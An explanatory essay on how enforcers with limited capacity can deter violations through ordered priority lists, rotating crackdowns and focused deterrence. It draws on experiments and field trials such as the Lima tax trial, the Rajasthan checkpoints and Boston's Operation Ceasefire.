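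Eeckhout and colleagues prove that, whatever the mix of people, the police never need more than two groups, one under heavier watch than the other. Sometimes one group is enough. If everyone gained only $10 from a crime with a $100 penalty, a risk of being caught slightly above 10 percent would deter the whole population, and a crackdown on half of it would waste effort. If gains are spread evenly from nothing to $100, a crackdown on half the population deters as many people as policing everyone equally, because moving an officer from one group to the other prevents as many crimes in the second as it allows in the first.

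Crackdowns of this kind work only if people know which group they are in before they decide, and if they can't switch groups. Grouping drivers by eye colour would meet the second condition, but grouping them by road would not, because they can take another road. The second condition is stricter than it sounds, because any enforcement that people can avoid by moving leads to displacement.

Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders used a similar policy. They announced radar checks on particular roads, following a schedule they planned at least a month ahead and rotated fairly mechanically. Eeckhout and colleagues studied records from 2000 to 2003 covering 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. They compared speeding under announced checks with speeding elsewhere to estimate the effect of more enforcement, and found that the value of the lives it would save was close to its cost. They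 used their model to infer that effect from the difference in speeding, so the result isn't independent evidence that crackdowns work better than even coverage.

Both of these models limit how many people the police can watch. A brown-eyed citizen who behaves still uses up a check, so good behaviour in one group never frees officers for the other. A priority list assumes that the enforcer can already see who is violating and lacks only the capacity to punish them. The enforcer can then use one unit of capacity to threaten many people in turn. Where finding violators takes up most of the enforcer's capacity, that capacity can't be reused in this way, and a rotating crackdown may be the best the enforcer can do.

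### Hiding the order

People at the bottom of a public list know they are safe, so an enforcer might prefer to keep some ranks private. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* cites Marina Halac and co-authors, who studied a related problem and found that a principal can gain by controlling what people know about the ranking.

Hiding the whole list would bring back the bad equilibrium, because people who know nothing about their own place all face the same odds, as they would under random enforcement. The enforcer would instead have to tell some people enough to ensure that they comply, while leaving others unsure whether they came next. Chassang and his co-authors chose public ranks because they wanted a scheme simple enough to test. This is reasonable, since a violator who struggles to reason through a public order is unlikely to do better with a partly secret one.

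### Deterrence that outlasts enforcement

In the simplest model, the people at the top of the list keep complying after the enforcer moves down it, because they would still be the first to face punishment if they relapsed. But an enforcer that visibly turns to another industry may struggle to convince firms in the previous one that it is still watching.

Dilmé and Garrett (2017) suggest in *Residual Deterrence* that firms might remain cautious because a regulator that has started inspecting an industry would rather continue for a while than stop and pay the startup costs again later. These costs are high. When the US Federal Trade Commission took on privacy violations by large companies in the late 2000s, it had to set up a forensics laboratory and hire new experts.

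In their model, firms can see convictions but not inspections. Suppose that inspecting an industry costs the regulator 10 a month, starting up costs another 20, and a conviction is worth 100 to it. If the regulator considers one month on its own, it will start inspecting only if the chance of catching an offence is at least 30 percent, but if it is already active, it will continue if the chance is at least 10 percent. Firms therefore offend less when they believe the regulator is already active.

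Firms learn from a conviction that the regulator is inspecting. Offending falls at once, then rises again as months pass without another conviction and firms increasingly suspect that the inspectors have left. This lingering deterrence disappears as start-up costs approach zero. The model assumes that the regulator mainly wants convictions, which Dilmé and Garrett think is realistic for many agencies. If the regulator cares only about preventing offences, there is also an equilibrium in which it never inspects and deters nobody.

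Start-up costs both help and hinder an enforcer working through a list. They give it some time after it moves on, but it incurs them again with every new industry, which is a reason to group similar violators together on the list.

### Keeping the promise

The induction proof assumes that the enforcer will do what it announced. Dilmé and Garrett point out that real enforcers often can't commit to this, partly because governments delegate the work to agencies with their own aims. If person 1 violates and turns out to be hard to punish, the enforcer will be tempted to skip to someone easier. Person 2 then has good reason to doubt that the enforcer will follow the list.

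Game theorists know this problem as the chain-store paradox. A shop with branches in many towns threatens to start a price war against any competitor that opens nearby. A price war costs more than it saves, so the shop won't fight in the last town, where there are no later competitors to deter. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the second-to-last town wouldn't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning rules out fighting in every earlier town. The step-by-step reasoning that makes a priority list work can also make it fail, if punishing a violator leaves the enforcer worse off in each case.

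*Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) describes the standard answer, which two pairs of economists published in 1982. If competitors think there is even a small chance that the shop enjoys fighting, a shop that doesn't enjoy it still has a reason to fight early on, to maintain that belief. An enforcer should likewise be willing to spend far more on punishing the first person who defies it than stopping that one violation is worth, because everyone further down the list is watching.

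The enforcer can also make its promise easier to keep by hiring investigators in advance and paying them whether or not they have a case, because it then saves nothing by backing down. Kapon and colleagues recommend giving each person a clear deadline, so that everyone notices if the enforcer lets it pass.

The safest rule is never to threaten more people than the enforcer can punish, but Kapon and colleagues show that this can be too cautious when people take time to respond. A city might have 50 days to collect taxes and be able to force payment from 20 people every 10 days. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, 100 people pay in total. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60 percent pay, 150 do. The city can force payment from the 20 people who refuse in each round, so it still carries out every threat.

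The same goes for deadlines. Suppose the city can make 100 forced collections in all, and 60 percent of people can find the money within 10 days and the rest within 25. With a 25-day deadline, the city can threaten two batches of 100 people, one after the other, and all 200 pay. With a 10-day deadline, 40 percent of each batch can't find the money in time, the city uses up forced collections on them, and only about 140 people pay.

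In both examples, the enforcer can carry out every threat that people defy, and its reputation depends on doing so. But this works only if no more people refuse than the enforcer forecast. If 50 percent of the 50 people refused instead of 40 percent, the city would have 25 cases and capacity for 20, and five people would learn that it had been bluffing.

### When to give way

Treisman argues that fighting every challenge can damage a defender's reputation more than conceding some. He defines appeasement as making one-sided concessions to a challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. The policy has had a bad name since Britain and France gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938, but Treisman thinks the usual case against it ignores the limits on a defender's resources.

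In his model, a central power faces two challengers in turn. A strong power wins the stake whenever it fights, a weak one wins nothing, and only the power itself knows which it is. Suppose each stake is worth 15, a fight reduces each side's payoff by 10, and the challengers think there is an 80 percent chance that the power is strong. Suppose also that a first fight is so exhausting that even a strong power could win only half as much from a second.

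If the power fights the first challenger, it would lose 10 and gain only 7.5 by fighting the second, so even a strong power wouldn't fight again. The second challenger knows this and goes ahead, leaving a strong power with a gain of 5. If the power gives way to the first challenger instead, it keeps the strength to fight the second. That challenger can give in and lose 15, or resist and face an 80 percent chance of losing 25, an average loss of 20. It therefore gives in, and the power gains 15. Since even a strong power would concede the first time, conceding doesn't make it look weak.

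Treisman's main example is Britain at the end of the nineteenth century. It backed down in three disputes with the United States, over Venezuela's border, a canal in Central America and Alaska's border. In those years it was also fighting the Boer War, which took up 300,000 troops at its height, and worrying about France and Russia. The concession over Venezuela did not encourage the French to stand firm in 1898, when British and French forces met at Fashoda in Sudan. Britain mobilised its navy, and France withdrew.

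Habsburg Spain did the opposite. From 1618 its ministers treated every crisis as a test of the monarchy's reputation. When Spain intervened in Italy, it had to cut spending on the war in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch responded by attacking more, and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. By 1640, Spain could not prevent revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

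Treisman doesn't claim that two cases test his theory, and Munich may be a counterexample. He also acknowledges that his model often allows either fighting or conceding to deter, and doesn't predict which will occur. Some of the outcomes in which conceding deters require observers to believe that a power that fights is weak, which he admits may seem unreasonable. In the example above, conceding deters without that belief, because after one fight nobody is strong enough for another.

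Other objections concern what the challenger does next. Machiavelli warned that people who see you yield will ask for more, though he thought this applied mainly when you have a single enemy. Conceding territory or money can also strengthen the challenger, making its next demand harder to refuse. Treisman agrees that conceding is never rational against a challenger trying to destroy its opponent in a single round. If the challenger has unlimited aims but makes limited demands each time, he thinks conceding can still help a state survive longer, because the state keeps the strength to deter others. He also accepts that his argument fails if winning a fight makes the winner stronger. *Goliath's Curse* (2010) gives more weight to reputation, arguing that states suffer a real loss when they appease and that a challenger could get its way by asking for less or offering something in return. Powerful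 challengers tend to underestimate that loss and offer too little, so even a much weaker state may refuse, as Finland did with the Soviet Union in 1939.

This dispute matters less for an enforcer with a priority list. Treisman's central power has to respond to whoever challenges it first, whereas an enforcer with a list chooses its first opponent and announces whom it will leave until later. It can leave a violator far down the list alone without breaking a promise, but not one it has named as its target. The ranking rule also leads to a conclusion much like Treisman's, since it places violators who would use up a lot of capacity and probably not comply later on the list.

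### Treating equals unequally

One objection to a priority list is that it punishes one violator and ignores another who has done exactly the same thing. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* responds that everyone who complies pays the same amount, whatever their rank. Rank affects only the treatment of people who refuse, and if the list works, hardly anyone does. Chassang and his co-authors would object to charging similar people different amounts, even though it might raise more money, because people who complied would then be treated unequally.

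This is a good reply when the threat reaches everyone, but a much weaker one when the enforcer runs out of capacity. In the example where 25 percent of people are undeterrable, 60 people give up their $40 gain while 15 others, just as able to comply, keep theirs because of their place on the list. Of the 25 people who can't or won't comply, 20 are punished and five aren't. Unequal treatment is then a normal part of the scheme, and both the people who complied and those who were unable to comply have grounds for complaint.

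Random enforcement isn't obviously fairer than a priority list. Everyone starts with the same risk, but if all hundred violate, only 20 are punished for what all of them did. An enforcer could offer the same equality by drawing the priority list in a public lottery before anyone decides whether to comply. The induction proof works however the enforcer chose the order, as long as the order is known. But a lottery ignores the ranking rule, so the threat will usually achieve less.

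Crackdowns make the problem harder because they work best when people can't leave the targeted group. Fixed traits such as eye colour are therefore ideal in theory, but in practice there is an obvious danger of targeting people by race. Eeckhout and colleagues note that economic work on racial profiling already includes the idea of focusing on an arbitrary part of the population. The Belgian police avoided this danger by targeting stretches of road and rotating them. Drivers could escape by taking another route, but no group of drivers faced extra attention permanently.

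## Laboratory and field experiments on ordered and unpredictable enforcement

In theory, a priority list deters everyone on it because each person reasons correctly about the people ahead of them. A crackdown works if people know where it is and can't avoid it. Economists have tested both ideas, in laboratory experiments with small stakes and in field experiments with taxpayers and drivers.

### An online tax game

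Chassang and his co-authors report an online experiment in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*. They ran 20 sessions of 40 people each on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and split each session into four groups of ten.

Every player started with 100 points, worth $8, and owed all of them in tax. Players could settle early for a price that rose from 80 to 92 points over the 30-second game. The tax office could audit two of the ten players, and it took all 100 points from anyone it audited. The software prevented two players in each group from settling, to represent people who can't or won't comply. Each group played four games, the first as practice.

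The four groups differed only in what they knew. When the office audited at random, 47.7 percent of the players who could settle did so. When players knew their place in the audit queue, 54.4 percent settled. That rose to 59.6 percent when they also saw what share of their group had settled, and to 66.6 percent when they also saw their updated rank, which counted only the people ahead of them who hadn't yet settled. These players paid an average of 40.1 points each to settle under random audits and 56.8 with updated ranks.

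Theory predicted a figure close to 100 percent for all three groups with a known queue. The office could audit 20 percent of players, and 20 percent were undeterrable, so α/q was 1 and the threat should have reached everyone. The paper attributes the shortfall mainly to people's limited ability to reason about what others will do.

The size of the groups probably explains much of it too, because the prediction holds only for large populations. Settling cost at least 80 points and saved 100, so it made sense only for a player who thought an audit was at least 80 percent likely. If each player ahead in the queue has a 20 percent chance of being unable to settle, the player in sixth place faces an audit only 74 percent of the time, even if everyone who can settle does. Players from sixth place down therefore had good reason to refuse, and a settlement rate of 54.4 percent seems close to what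 these incentives would produce.

Players who saw their updated rank could do better, but not perfectly. Two players couldn't settle, and the software always placed one of them in the bottom half of the queue. On average, two of the other eight players stood behind both of them, where no audit would reach. The highest rate one could expect was therefore about 75 percent, and the group reached 66.6 percent.

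The updated ranks worked by letting more players know they were fourth or higher when they became able to settle, which made the right choice easier to see. They didn't make people better at strategy, since among players who knew this, the settlement rate was the same with updates as without. An enforcer with a long list may therefore do better to tell people when their turn has come than to publish the list and hope they work it out.

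### Why random audits didn't produce two kinds of group

Under random enforcement, the results had a single peak, with about half the players settling. If random enforcement has a high-violation and a low-violation equilibrium, almost everyone should have settled in some groups and hardly anyone in others. The experiment didn't test why this didn't happen.

One possible reason is that players facing random audits learned nothing during the game about what the others were doing. A group that plays four half-minute games with so little information has few chances to move towards either extreme.

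Groups of ten may also have had only one equilibrium. Two players could never settle, so anyone else who refused alone would still be one of three people sharing two audits. That player's expected loss was 67 points, less than the lowest settlement price. Refusing was therefore better whatever the others did, and players who cared only about their average winnings would all have refused.

So it is surprising that so many people settled. About six players in ten didn't settle, so each had about a one-in-three chance of an audit and lost 32 points on average. The people who settled gave up at least 80 points to avoid that average loss. Players earned an average of $3.20 from the game across the whole experiment, while someone who always settled as soon as possible would have earned 99 cents. Perhaps the people who settled disliked risk, misjudged the odds or felt that they ought to pay. Whatever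 the reason, the experiment is good evidence that a known order raises compliance, but it provides little evidence about whether random enforcement traps people in widespread violation.

### Collecting property tax in Lima

Kapon and colleagues then tried the method on real debts in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, Peru. The district knew who owed property tax and charges for services such as rubbish collection, but it could issue only about 400 orders a month to garnish bank accounts, which means taking the money directly from the debtor's bank. It had to send a legal writ before garnishing an account, but writs were cheap and it could issue nearly 6,000 a month.

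In April 2021, 13,432 taxpayers had missed the first payment deadline of the year and owed more than 100 soles, or about $25. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to the district's usual procedure, in which officials notified debtors in bulk, sent writs to most of those who still hadn't paid, and later garnished some accounts. Officials tended to go after the largest debts first, but they didn't follow or announce a strict order.

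The researchers ranked the other half by how much they owed and their likelihood of paying, as predicted from earlier records. The 400 highest-ranked people who hadn't paid more than half their bill formed the top group. Each received a letter threatening collection by a fixed date, on average six weeks away. The next 400 formed a middle group, with a 12-week deadline and a warning that they could move up at any time. Everyone else received a letter stating their debt and saying that they might be moved to a higher group. Each week, the researchers filled the places of people who had paid. In June, they enlarged the top group to 600 because the district was using far fewer garnishments than it could.

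By early September, the ranked half had paid 9.2 percent more than the other half. Enforcement capacity can't explain the difference, because officials had garnished almost the same number of people in each half, 533 in the ranked half and 531 in the other. A few very large bills can distort a total, so Kapon and colleagues also estimated the gain from how often people made payments, whatever the amount, and found 7.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 10.5. The ranked half also needed far fewer writs, 1,306 compared with 3,620.

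The threat alone sped up payment. Even in the early weeks, before officials had acted against anyone in either group, people sent the first batch of letters paid faster than similar people in the other half. Officials also kept most of their promises, garnishing 353 of the 371 people in the top group who missed the deadline for their first-quarter debt, although on average 19 days late. This may have helped the district's reputation. Second-quarter debts among people ranked high enough for the top group averaged about 1.0 times their first-quarter debts, compared with 1.2 times for similar people under the usual procedure.

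The trial supports dynamic concentration more than the long chain of reasoning behind a published list. The letter to the top group gave a date and the consequence of missing it, but didn't mention a ranking. The middle group's letter came closer to testing whether people think ahead, since it warned them that they could soon be in the top group, but it had little effect.

Jesús María collected most of its taxes in the end, so the trial does not show a district being rescued from enforcement swamping. The district had also refused to offer tax amnesties for two years, which made its threats easier to believe. A poorer or less organised district might struggle to run the scheme. However, the trial may have understated the benefit, because the ranked procedure took less work and staff assigned to it often helped with the other half, where they could then send more writs.

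### Fewer threats or more threats

Kapon and colleagues built a statistical model of how payments responded to each letter and action, then used it to simulate and compare other ways of running the scheme. They assumed that people would react to a threat as they did in the trial, as long as officials kept their promises.

| Simulated policy | Change in revenue | People put in top group | Writs | Garnishments |
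|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial as it happened | +7.5% | 1,862 | 1,101 | 557 |
| Strict six-week deadline | +1.8% | 1,101 | 699 | 536 |
| Eight-week deadline | +5.9% | 1,500 | 911 | 552 |
| Eight weeks, with as many writs as the usual procedure | +10.8% | 1,523 | 3,450 | 547 |
| Same, but ranked only by tax owed | +12.3% | 1,451 | 3,450 | 595 |
| Policy the district adopted | +11.3% | 1,000 | 3,450 | 641 |

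The researchers had planned a strict six-week deadline, but garnishments ran late, so people had about nine weeks. This delay accounts for some of the trial's success. With only six weeks, more people would miss the deadline and need garnishing, so the district would have to threaten about 40 percent fewer people to keep the number of garnishments the same. The estimated gain under the strict deadline is too small to distinguish from zero.

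The main difficulty with concentrating threats is that people outside the top group feel less pressure, although many of them could pay. Those in the top group pay sooner, but there are fewer of them. This would matter less if people paid at once, because the district could immediately threaten someone else. If they take a month, the district can use the same capacity only three times in a quarter.

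The district adopted a simpler version with two rounds of 500 threats, each with a seven-week deadline. It ranked people by what they owed and kept sending writs widely. Kapon and colleagues estimate that their method's overall gain is roughly 10 percent for the same collection effort. The adopted policy gains slightly more in the simulation, but it uses 641 garnishments, 84 more than the simulated trial, so some of its extra revenue comes from extra punishment.

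### Weak threats and useful doubt

The other awkward result is Kapon and colleagues' estimate that receiving a writ raised the chance of a payment in the following week by about 3.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 3.6 points from joining the top group. If credibility were all that mattered, the ordinary writs should have been a much weaker threat. Under the usual procedure, officials followed up with garnishment after only 31 percent of ignored writs, compared with more than 97 percent in the ranked half.

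The finding surprised the researchers, since residents had seen such writs before and could have learned that most led to no further action. Part of the explanation may be that a writ opens the formal collection process, which can bring a 10 percent penalty and a listing with a credit agency. People may also react to an official document without estimating the odds. In either case, an enforcer that stopped sending cheap warnings to concentrate on a few firm threats could lose revenue, and the simulations suggest doing both.

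People do respond somewhat to the odds, however. The lowest-ranked taxpayers received letters implying that the district wouldn't get to them soon, and they paid slightly less often than similar people under the usual procedure. Kapon and colleagues suggest telling such people less about their rank and still garnishing a few of them, so that they don't come to believe they are safe.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that uncertainty about enforcement can deter people without raising the average penalty. In a computer game about speeding, players earned 60 cents for obeying the limit and $1 for speeding without getting caught. One enforcement regime caught a third of speeders and fined them 90 cents, and the other caught two-thirds and fined them 45 cents. The average fine was 30 cents under both, so speeding earned 70 cents on average. About 60 percent of players sped when they didn't know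 which regime applied, significantly fewer than when they did know. But the players knew that one of the two regimes was in force, so this isn't evidence that an enforcer can deter people by staying silent about whether it will enforce the rule at all.

### Rewarding the first to confess

An enforcer can also set violators against one another by offering leniency to whoever reports first. Prosecutors do this when they give an early witness a lighter sentence than the rest of the group. *Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) tested the idea with 288 students in a Harvard laboratory.

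The students played in pairs. Each first decided whether to take part in a harmful act that would earn both of them between 200 and 1,600 tokens, with 29 tokens worth a dollar. It went ahead only if both agreed. They then had 90 seconds to report it or stay silent. The fine was 900 tokens. If neither reported, each had a 40 percent chance of being detected. If only one reported, the silent partner's chance rose to 90 percent. Under strong leniency, the first to report paid 300 tokens, and under mild leniency 420. The second to report always paid the full fine.

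| | Strong leniency | Mild leniency | No leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who reported | 90% | 76% | 6% |
| Participants detected | 99% | 96% | 53% |
| Average fine in tokens | 588 | 638 | 476 |
| Harmful acts deterred | 19% | 17% | 27% |

Reporting was common and fast. Students took an average of three to five seconds to choose when leniency was offered, compared with 16 seconds when it was not.

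In the tipping model, violators do better if they stick together, and the results under mild leniency bear on this weakness. Two silent partners each faced an average fine of 360 tokens, less than the 420 that either would pay for reporting first. Mutual silence was therefore an equilibrium, and the better one for both. But a student who stayed silent while the other reported could expect to lose 810, and only 5 percent of pairs both stayed silent. People who would all gain by holding out together may therefore give in because they don't trust one another, at least if they can't talk or make side payments.

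Leniency did not deter more of the harmful acts. In theory, strong leniency should have deterred 31 percent of them, mild leniency 54 percent, and no leniency 8 percent. The actual rates were 19, 17 and 27 percent, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Landeo and Spier suggest that students overestimated their chances of reporting first. If both students race to report, each has an even chance of being first, and the average fine under strong leniency is 600 tokens. A student who is sure of being first expects to pay only 300, so an act worth 500 tokens looks profitable.

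A priority list avoids this mistake because the enforcer assigns the places, so the person at the top can't wrongly think they are at the bottom. Still, the result is a reason for caution about evidence on compliance after a violation. The Lima trial, like the reporting stage of the leniency game, mostly measured what people did once they had broken the rule. It is easier to show that enforcement gets violators to pay or confess than to show that it persuades people not to break the rule.

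### Surprise checkpoints in Rajasthan

The strongest field evidence in this section for unpredictable enforcement comes from a trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan. *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, reports that researchers working with the state police randomly chose 123 of 183 police stations in 11 districts to run checkpoints. The other 60 received no new instructions or resources.

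In the trial reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019), some police stations kept their checkpoints at the single best location, while others rotated them among three locations. The trial also varied how intensively the police ran the checkpoints. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either.

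The estimates cover a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it. In an earlier version of the paper, Banerjee and colleagues noted that fixed checkpoints might do well in a short campaign, because the police could stay on the most productive road until drivers realised the campaign had started. Two months was evidently long enough for drivers to find out. According to The News Minute's *19 die daily in drunk-driving mishaps in India*, people learn where the regular checkpoints are and change their routes.

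Concentrating checks on the road that originally had the most drunk driving would therefore have been a mistake. Banerjee (2017) reports in the trial's registry entry that the best policy would put half of all checks on roads that originally had less. Checks on those roads would catch few drivers at first, but they would block the detours drivers used to avoid the main checkpoint.

The theory of crackdowns has to rule out this displacement. The Rajasthan trial compared randomly chosen police stations and counted accidents and deaths, so its evidence is more direct than that of the Belgian speeding study.

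### When people can hide or move

People who know exactly where and when enforcement will happen have three options. They can comply and give up the gain from violating, g. They can violate openly and accept the penalty, s. Or they can dodge the enforcer by taking another road, hiding the evidence or waiting for the inspectors to leave, which imposes some burden, h. They comply only if g is smaller than both s and h. Once dodging is their best option, raising the penalty doesn't change their choice.

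Suppose that driving home drunk is worth $40 to someone, the fine is $150, and a detour around a known checkpoint costs $5. The driver takes the detour and is still $35 ahead. If the police could instead be on any of three roads and the driver can't tell which, no detour is safe. The risk of being caught is one in three, so the expected fine is $50 and the driver is better off taking a taxi. The police can do this without extra officers. But as in Lazear's speeding example, secrecy stops working if the police could be in so many places that the risk at each is too low to deter anyone.

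Taxpayers in Lima had much less room to dodge. The district already knew what they owed, and they couldn't move their property elsewhere. Some residents could escape garnishment because they had no bank account, but most had to pay now or pay later with a penalty. Players in the online game couldn't dodge at all, because they had no way to hide income. The best results for ordered threats therefore come from settings where people could do little except comply or take the punishment.

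An enforcer may be able to combine order and surprise by announcing whom it will punish first without revealing how it will look for violations. A tax office could publish the order in which it will pursue known debts while keeping its inspections for hidden income unpredictable. People at the top of the list would then have a reason to comply, and they would find it harder to fake compliance because they couldn't predict the inspections.

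## Operation Ceasefire and the focused-deterrence programmes that followed

Operation Ceasefire, which Boston launched in 1996, tried to stop gang shootings across the whole city with a police unit of about 40 officers, who could deal thoroughly with only a few gangs at a time. Complying is also more dangerous for gang members than for taxpayers or drivers. Paying a tax or slowing down takes some money or time, but a gang member who puts his gun away may get shot.

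### Sixty gangs and one small police unit

For most of the 1980s, Boston had about 28 homicide victims aged 24 or under each year. After crack cocaine arrived in 1986, the number rose to a peak of 73 in 1990, then averaged about 45 a year until 1995, according to Braga, Hureau and Winship (2008), in *Losing Faith?*. In 1995, a working group of Harvard researchers, police, probation officers and youth workers set out to find who was responsible. They counted about 60 loose neighbourhood gangs. Only 1 percent of the city's young people were members, but the gangs accounted for at least 60 percent of the youth killings. Most of the gang killings arose from personal feuds and had little to do with drugs or money.

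Police had already found a way to deal with one such gang, according to a history the programme's designers wrote for the US Office of Justice Programs. After a run of shootings by a gang on Wendover Street, the city's gang unit, the Youth Violence Strike Force, spent three months enforcing every law it could against that gang alone. Officers shut down its drug sales, served old warrants, made arrests for public drinking and took away unregistered cars, and probation officers made extra visits. They all told the gang that they had come because of the shooting and would leave when it stopped. Eventually, people brought paper bags full of guns to the unit's headquarters.

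The working group wanted to make this the routine response to gang violence, but the city had too many feuds. The group estimated that it could run at most three or four such operations at once, so it planned to work its way through the network of feuds. If gangs A and B were fighting, it would start with them. Once they were quiet, it would visit their enemies, point to what had just happened to A and B, and promise the same to anyone who provoked either gang. This was dynamic concentration, though not under that name. The designers also hoped for what they called a firebreak. If each shooting led to the next, a long enough pause might keep the violence from returning.

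### The Vamp Hill Kings

The first real test came in early 1996, when members of a gang called the Vamp Hill Kings began killing one another. The working group debated whether to warn them first, but decided to act and explain afterwards so that its later warnings would be credible.

Police cut the street drug trade in the area by almost 80 percent. The juvenile authorities took four Kings off the street, immigration officials deported another, and federal prosecutors took the case of one who had drawn a gun on an officer. An animal-welfare society removed the gang's fighting dogs. The Kings held out for weeks. Someone murdered one of them in his own house minutes after officers had urged his mother to keep him indoors. By early May the street was quiet, though the designers admit they couldn't tell whether the operation had worked or the feud had ended on its own.

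On 15 May, about a dozen Kings attended the first call-in, at a local courthouse. Officials from every agency sat at one table, beside posters describing what had just happened to the gang. Many of the Kings smiled and scoffed until a federal prosecutor told them he could send them to federal prison without parole. The head of the city's youth workers sat in the audience to set himself apart from the enforcers. He offered the Kings jobs, a way back into school and protection from their enemies.

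The officials called their position "a promise, not a deal". A gang that stopped shooting would not earn permission to sell drugs, because ordinary policing would continue. If a gang member killed someone, the whole gang would get the treatment the Kings had just received.

### How closely this resembles a priority list

A priority list fixes in advance the order in which the police deal with gangs, whereas under Boston's rule they dealt first with whichever gang killed next. When the city is quiet, the two rules have much the same effect. A gang considering a killing knows that the police have nobody else to deal with, so no gang wants to go first.

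The Boston rule is a weaker deterrent when the police are already responding to several gangs. A gang that kills while they are busy with four others may not face a response until later, whereas the person at the top of a fixed list always comes first. Boston was probably in this position before Ceasefire. If each operation takes three months, as it did on Wendover Street, a unit that can run three or four at a time can complete 12 to 16 a year. There were 45 youth killings a year, and 60 percent of them, or 27, were gang-related. One operation might deal with several killings if they came from the same feud, but the police would still have been stretched. In 1999 there were only five gang-related youth killings, and the same unit could have responded to every one.

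The programme also punished a whole group for a killing by one member, which gave the others a reason to restrain him. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* cites research finding that Chicago gangs kept guns away from their younger and more impulsive members because of how the police responded to gun violence. An obvious objection is that this is unfair to members who had no part in the killing. Boston's police could use only legal measures against them, but this limited the police little because gang members broke so many minor laws.

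Gang members also differ from the violators in the tipping model, who all do better if they all violate. Many gang members carry guns because their enemies do, and would be safer if everyone stopped. A threat against every gang also reassures them that their rivals are under the same pressure, which makes the enforcer's job easier than it was with Al and Bob.

The offers of help matter too, because they make stopping more attractive. In the example of the hundred, if help reduced the $40 net gain from violating to $30, the tipping point would rise from 50 violators to about 67 without any extra enforcement.

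### Did it reduce killings in Boston?

*Problem-Oriented Policing, Deterrence, and Youth Violence* (Braga, Kennedy and colleagues, 2001) used monthly figures from 1991 to 1998 to compare Boston before and after the programme began. It adjusted for existing trends and for changes in the youth population, employment and drug markets.

| Monthly measure | Change after Ceasefire |
|---|---|
| Youth homicides | −63% |
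| Calls to police reporting shots | −32% |
| Gun assaults | −25% |
| Youth gun assaults in one high-risk district | −44% |

In a city with 45 youth killings a year, a 63 percent fall takes the number from nearly four a month to between one and two. Braga, Kennedy and colleagues also compared Boston with other large American cities and with cities in New England, and found that its decline stood out from most of them.

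However, the programme covered the whole city, so there were no untreated gangs in Boston to compare with the treated ones. The study couldn't show that the gangs the police had warned were the ones that stopped shooting. Homicide was also falling in most large American cities at the time, whether or not they had a similar programme. Braga and Kennedy had helped design the programme they were evaluating, which is another reason to want an independent check. A National Academies panel found the link with Ceasefire compelling but thought it hard to say how much of the fall in Boston the programme had caused. Braga, Winship and Turchan (2019), in *Partnership, Accountability, and Innovation*, accept that other factors caused some of it.

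Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005), in *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?*, provided an independent check by comparing homicide trends in the 95 largest American cities from 1992 to 2001, adjusting for conditions such as male unemployment and family income. They found some sign that homicide had fallen faster in Boston than elsewhere, but the city had too few killings to support a strong conclusion. They found stronger evidence for Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, which relied on federal prosecution of gun crimes. Homicide fell significantly more in Richmond than in other cities, although the effect may have been small.

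When a city has few killings, the yearly count can vary widely by chance. If the underlying rate is 15 a year and the killings are independent, the count will be between 8 and 23 in most years. Feuds make the variation larger, because one killing leads to another.

Boston revived Ceasefire in 2007, which made a better test possible. Braga, Hureau and Papachristos published the results in 2014, and the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Groups* page summarises the design. The researchers matched the 19 gangs in the programme with other Boston gangs on nine characteristics, including size and recent shootings, and excluded from the comparison any gang with ties to the 19. Shootings involving the treated gangs fell by 31 percent relative to the matched gangs, and the declines followed the timing of the treatment.

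This figure isn't directly comparable with the original 63 percent, because the 2014 study counted shootings and the 63 percent refers to killings. The 2001 study's own figures for gun assaults and reported shots, 25 and 32 percent, are close to 31. Better methods probably did shrink the estimated effect, but the comparison doesn't show that they halved it, as people often conclude. The estimate for killings was always the least reliable, because it was based on the fewest events.

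### What happened when it stopped

In January 2000, Gary French, the detective who had run Ceasefire since 1996, moved to the sexual assault unit. His successor stopped holding the regular meetings, and the gang unit returned to tasks such as serving warrants. The department applied some of Ceasefire's methods to other problems, including unsolved shootings and prisoners returning home. Braga, Hureau and Winship think many of these projects were good policing, but the projects left no group whose only job was to stop gang feuds.

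Youth killings rose from 15 in 2000 to 26 in each of the next two years, and reached 39 in 2006. Gang-related youth killings rose from 5 in 1999 to 30 in 2006. The police were slow to notice because they were tracking total homicides, which fell from 68 in 2001 to 42 in 2003. Gang killings barely changed over those two years, but the drop in the total looked like success.

This counts against the strongest version of the firebreak idea, in which peace sustains itself. It fits the tipping model better, because in that model a city stays peaceful only while a lone violator expects punishment. Boston still had a gang unit in 2001, but nobody was using it to carry out the promised punishment.

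The department also lost 200 patrol officers between 2000 and 2005 and changed commissioners. Its partnership with local black clergy, which had helped win public support for Ceasefire, ran into trouble in the same years. If the other changes of the 1990s are a reason to doubt the 63 percent figure, these are just as much a reason to doubt that one officer's transfer caused the relapse. But youth killings fell again after the programme returned in 2007, and three changes in the expected direction are less likely to be coincidence than one.

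### Fifty evaluations

Other cities copied Boston, and the programmes now come in three main types. Some warn gangs, as Boston did, and others warn individuals with long records of violence. The third type, aimed at drug markets, builds a case against each non-violent dealer, then suspends it and invites the dealer to a meeting with family, police and neighbours. If the dealer starts selling again, prosecutors activate the case. Prosecutors with little capacity can threaten many dealers this way because they have already done most of the work on each case.

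The 2019 review covered 24 evaluations, 19 of which found at least one noteworthy reduction in crime. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Focused deterrence* page, written for people who commission such programmes in England and Wales, gives an average reduction of 33 percent for those studies. Gang programmes had the largest effects and drug-market programmes the smallest, even though the drug-market programmes' threats took the least effort to carry out. The reviewers say that drug-market programmes were the most likely to have problems in practice.

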